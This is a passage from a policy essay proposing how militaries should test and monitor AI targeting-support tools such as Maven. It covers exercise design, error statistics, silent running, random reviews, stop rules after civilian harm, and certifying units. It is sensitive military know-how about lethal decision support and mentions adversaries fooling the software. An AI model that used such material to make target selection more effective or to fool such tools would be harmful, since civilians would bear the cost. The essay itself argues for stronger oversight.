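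The tool should process these scenes just as it would in a war, using the faulty database. The Pentagon's testing manual already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). If the tool makes few mistakes, the organisers can plant some wrong labels to see whether staff catch them. They should count the planted errors separately, because these measure the staff's checking and not the tool's accuracy.

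Some scenes should also contain a problem that the tool does not flag. Kahn and colleagues could not test at West Point whether people overlook such problems, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This may be one of the most dangerous kinds of mistake, since some staff reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance before the Minab strike.

Staff who see a school every ten minutes will start looking for schools, so they will probably perform better in the trial than in a real war. Adding long runs of ordinary scenes would reduce this effect but make the trial longer. Organisers should also report the error rate for each type of scene, since an overall precision figure would depend on the trial's artificial mix of scenes.

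The first stage Wolf describes is the decision about who is a lawful target. An exercise can't reveal mistakes made at this stage because the answer sheet would contain the same mistakes, so independent lawyers should check the answer sheet before the trial.

### What to record

The organisers should fix the list of outcomes before the first session, as the MASAI researchers did with their main result. A reasonable list would be:

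- wrong nominations, as a share of the non-targets examined
- real targets missed
- civilians missed, meaning people or protected buildings near a target that the nomination didn't mention
- correct refusals, especially of the tool's wrong suggestions, and mistaken refusals of its right ones
- time per decision, divided between assembling the data and checking it
- simulated deaths among civilians
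- the staff's workload and their confidence in each decision.

To count simulated deaths, the organisers would use their own record of who was in and around each building. They would apply the same weapon to every target the cell approved and count the civilians within its effects. The count should separate people killed at wrong targets from those killed near correct ones. It would be only as accurate as the model of the weapon's effects, but using the same model in every session would at least make the comparison between sessions fair.

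An analyst who keeps a correct answer when the tool's label differs may have checked carefully or may just be stubborn. For a random fifth of the scenes, staff could record their own view before seeing the tool's label. Evaluators could then tell whether the label had changed someone's mind or only matched what they already thought. Staff shouldn't do this for every scene, because forming an independent view first might itself reduce errors.

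The people who score the results shouldn't know which sessions used the tool, and they need expertise in the job. The AI's mistakes in the second DASH experiment were subtle, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, and a scorer without experience of the job could easily miss them.

### How many cases are enough?

If a cell makes no mistakes about schools in 20 scenes, its true error rate could still be high. Suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect score, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

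(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 30 cases, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 independent cases supports an error rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free cases.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons about keyhole operations. None of the published series in the paper included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. But some series were so small that the true risk could have been as high as 12 in 100, and even in the most reassuring series it could have been as high as 4 in 1,000.

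In the invented exercise, suppose one candidate in ten is a school, clinic or home. Each cell would examine 22 of these with the tool across its two sessions, so 48 cells would examine 1,056. If they nominated none of them, the rule would give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the error rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 136 cells, again with no errors. Even one error raises the limit considerably. For 300 cases, the limit is 1 percent with no errors, about 1.6 percent with one and about 2.6 percent with three.

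All these figures assume that the cases are independent, but they wouldn't be entirely, because a careless cell will make several mistakes and an easy scene will be easy for everyone. If 30 cells each make ten decisions, and decisions within the same cell have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction reduces 300 cases to the equivalent of about 158. The upper limit then almost doubles, to 1.9 percent. Adding cells and new scenes is therefore better than having the same few people work longer.

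A trial also needs many cases to compare two error rates. It needs about 1,350 non-targets in each type of session to distinguish reliably between the 10 and 7 percent in the table. Forty-eight cells would provide 1,440, which is just enough if they are close to independent. An exercise of this size could show whether a tool changes the rate of common mistakes, but it could not establish that a catastrophic mistake is as rare as one in a thousand.

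### Measuring in a real war

No army could ethically draw lots to decide which houses to bomb, but it can learn more from the decisions it is already making.

Before relying on a tool in a new region, staff can run it silently. The tool processes live data, but the staff don't see its output. Evaluators later compare its suggestions with the staff's decisions and with what turned out to be true. A silent run could reveal that a model fails in snow or jungle before anyone acts on its mistakes. It can't show how staff would respond to the output, and it would miss any object that both the staff and the tool overlooked.

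Hiding the tool's output also creates a moral problem if the tool detects children beside an approved target. ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, used a sensible compromise. Radiologists read the X-rays without seeing the AI's results, but any case above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. A military trial could similarly reveal the output whenever the tool detected signs of civilians.

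Once a cell uses the tool's output, a separate team can review a random sample of nominations before any strike, without seeing the tool's label or the cell's verdict. A cell with 200 nominations a day could send 10 of them for review, or 300 a month. These reviews could detect a gradual decline in checking, or the effect of lowering a confidence threshold. The reporting on Lavender mentions only one such sample.

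Reviewers will miss any mistake that comes from a source they share with the cell. If they rely on the same outdated record, they will also approve a school as a target, so they need evidence the cell didn't use, such as a new satellite image. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong nominations, finding none in 300 supports an error rate below about 2 percent, not 1 percent. The sample should also include rejected candidates, or the reviewers won't find the targets that the cell missed.

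Another method is to introduce the tool to different units at different times, in random order. Evaluators can then compare units that have the tool with units still waiting for it, and compare each unit before and after it gets the tool. In Somalia this might have separated the effect of Maven from the effect of the looser strike rules, which applied to everyone. The method can detect changes in how many strikes a unit carries out, how often it asks for vetting and how many civilians each strike harms. But a trial with few units may record too few deaths to support a conclusion, and a commander will want to give the tool first to the unit in the heaviest fighting rather than in random order. Every US combatant command already uses Maven, so the method would now work only for major new functions.

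Militaries should also keep a log for every nomination, with the software version, what it flagged, which images staff opened and how long they spent on them. The log's reference number should also appear in the strike record and any civilian harm assessment. With such logs, Central Command could have checked whether its software had helped to select the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Militaries could also look for patterns, for example whether most of the strikes that harmed civilians came from nominations that staff had opened for less than a minute. The logs wouldn't include deaths that nobody reported, and they couldn't show what staff would have done without the tool.

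### When should use stop?

Brian Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that Congress create a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed more than an agreed amount. The Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability or legality.

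After one terrible strike, the possibility that other targets share the same fault is a better reason to pause than the error rate, since one strike doesn't establish that the rate is high.

Hudson says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so switching it off could have halted the campaign or sent staff back to manual methods they no longer practised. A narrower rule would often be enough. After Minab, the military could have paused strikes on fixed sites until someone had compared each site's record with a recent image, while still allowing attacks on mobile launchers.

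A rule that relies only on admitted harm would also reward commanders for not investigating. The trigger should therefore accept outside evidence, including from journalists and monitoring groups. It would still miss harm that nobody documented, and it would take effect only after people had already been harmed.

The random reviews could trigger a pause earlier. Suppose leaders set an error limit of 1 percent and reviewers check 300 nominations a month. A cell exactly at the limit would average about three errors a month. If eight errors triggered a pause, that cell would have about a 1 percent chance of an unnecessary pause each month. If its error rate rose to 3 percent, the chance of a pause within a month would be about two in three. The threshold could be lower for schools and homes than for empty ground.

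### Certifying the unit as well as the software

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) proposes a "continuous certification cycle" for units that use decision support. Leaders would certify that the organisation, not only its software, can carry out a commander's intent with the tool. Because wartime conditions keep changing, they would repeat this assessment frequently or even continuously. Units would routinely log how they used the tool and how well it worked, and commanders would consider sharing those figures with data scientists, testing experts and operations analysts.

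CSET also recommends training and qualifying operators, and setting demanding examinations for those whose tools contribute to lethal decisions. Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, similar to a weapons safety officer, who would report incidents to a central repository. The military could publish some of these reports. Commanders should be able to restrict or withdraw a tool when conditions change. CSET's example of good practice is the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which can fire by itself, but only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol.

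This is a good proposal because the same model can be safe with one team and dangerous with another. But CSET doesn't say which errors to measure or what error rate would make a unit lose its certificate. A commander under pressure to produce targets might also certify their own staff too readily. The exercise could serve as the certification test if someone outside the unit marked it.

Certification would have to keep up with software updates. The 18th Airborne Corps has updated its software about once every five days, and no army could run a full exercise that often. An army could instead test each update automatically on a fixed set of scenes, which would show if the model had become worse at, for example, recognising lorries. It would also have to retest the staff every few months and after any major change, because the automatic test would not show whether they were still checking the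 model's output as well as before.

Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, already tells teams to keep testing systems in use and to watch for drift, human error, misuse and loss of skill. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, suggests that organisations ask whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability. This guidance is sensible, but a unit can follow it without producing an error rate.

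### Secrecy, cost, delay and enemy adaptation

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish every result, but it doesn't prevent a trial. The Air Force held its third DASH experiment at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, and Henley reports that it deliberately kept the classification low so that allies could take part, as Canadian and British operators did. An open version of a targeting trial could use invented places and commercial imagery, and a classified version could repeat some scenes with secret sensors. The military could publish the method, the number of cases and whether the tool passed, and give Congress the detailed error rates. It should keep secret which kind of camouflage netting fools the software.

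The staff time would be cheap compared with these programmes. If each of the 240 participants spent three days on the exercise at $1,000 a day, their time would cost $720,000, less than 0.1 percent of Maven's contract limit of nearly $1.3 billion. Building the scenes, hiring actors and scoring the results would probably cost far more than the staff time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that finding problems early can save money, because design changes cost more later in development.

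Delay is a more serious objection, since soldiers or civilians might die while a tool that could have saved them awaits approval. Courtney reports that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, whereas Hegseth wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release. Another three-month trial for every model would be unrealistic. But silent running can begin at once, and commanders could allow low-risk uses, such as sorting supply requests, before the exercise is complete.

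In a later report, CSET recommends deploying decision support in command centres during real operations, so that users can develop good methods and tell engineers what goes wrong. It also recommends that teams at the combatant commands help with data and evaluation. Users need this help because they can report a slow screen on their own but often never learn that a target was wrong.

A trial should ask operators how much they trust the tool and check whether their trust matches its performance. Laboratory tests aren't enough. One essay in War on the Rocks cites radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field, and argues that operators' trust should be the deciding standard. But trust isn't a reliable measure of accuracy, because in the West Point experiment a reassuring description raised trust without changing accuracy.

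An enemy will adapt to whatever the tool does well, so any result is valid for only a limited time. If the enemy starts parking launchers in school playgrounds or painting lorries to look like launchers, last year's 300 cases without an error provide little reassurance. The organisers should replace some scenes in every trial, set an expiry date for the results and employ a team to try to fool the tool. Adaptation is also a reason to test more often, because a military that doesn't test will discover new tricks through its own mistakes.

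### Who could run the tests?

The Pentagon's operational test office is the obvious choice to oversee such trials because it wrote the manual on testing AI. But after the staff cuts, it would need more people to do this well.

The armed services have their own testers. Courtney found that each service also sets its own standards for how much evidence is enough, including sample sizes, and needn't accept another's results. One service might certify a tool after 300 cases and another after 30. A joint standard could set the types of scene to test, the minimum number of cases and the outcomes every service must report.

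Outside researchers could help with the parts of a trial that most need independence. CNA has the incident data to design realistic scenes, although it works for the Navy and so isn't completely independent. Kahn and colleagues, from two universities and West Point, have shown that academics can run experiments with future officers, and they suggest testing whole teams next. GAO, which audits for Congress, could check the methods and results even if it didn't run the sessions.

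The test office could hold the scenes and answers, the services could provide the cells, and outside experts could score the decisions. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the MASAI trial, and this one should be publicly funded too. The company that makes the tool would have to install it and could help fix faults, but it shouldn't see the scenes beforehand.
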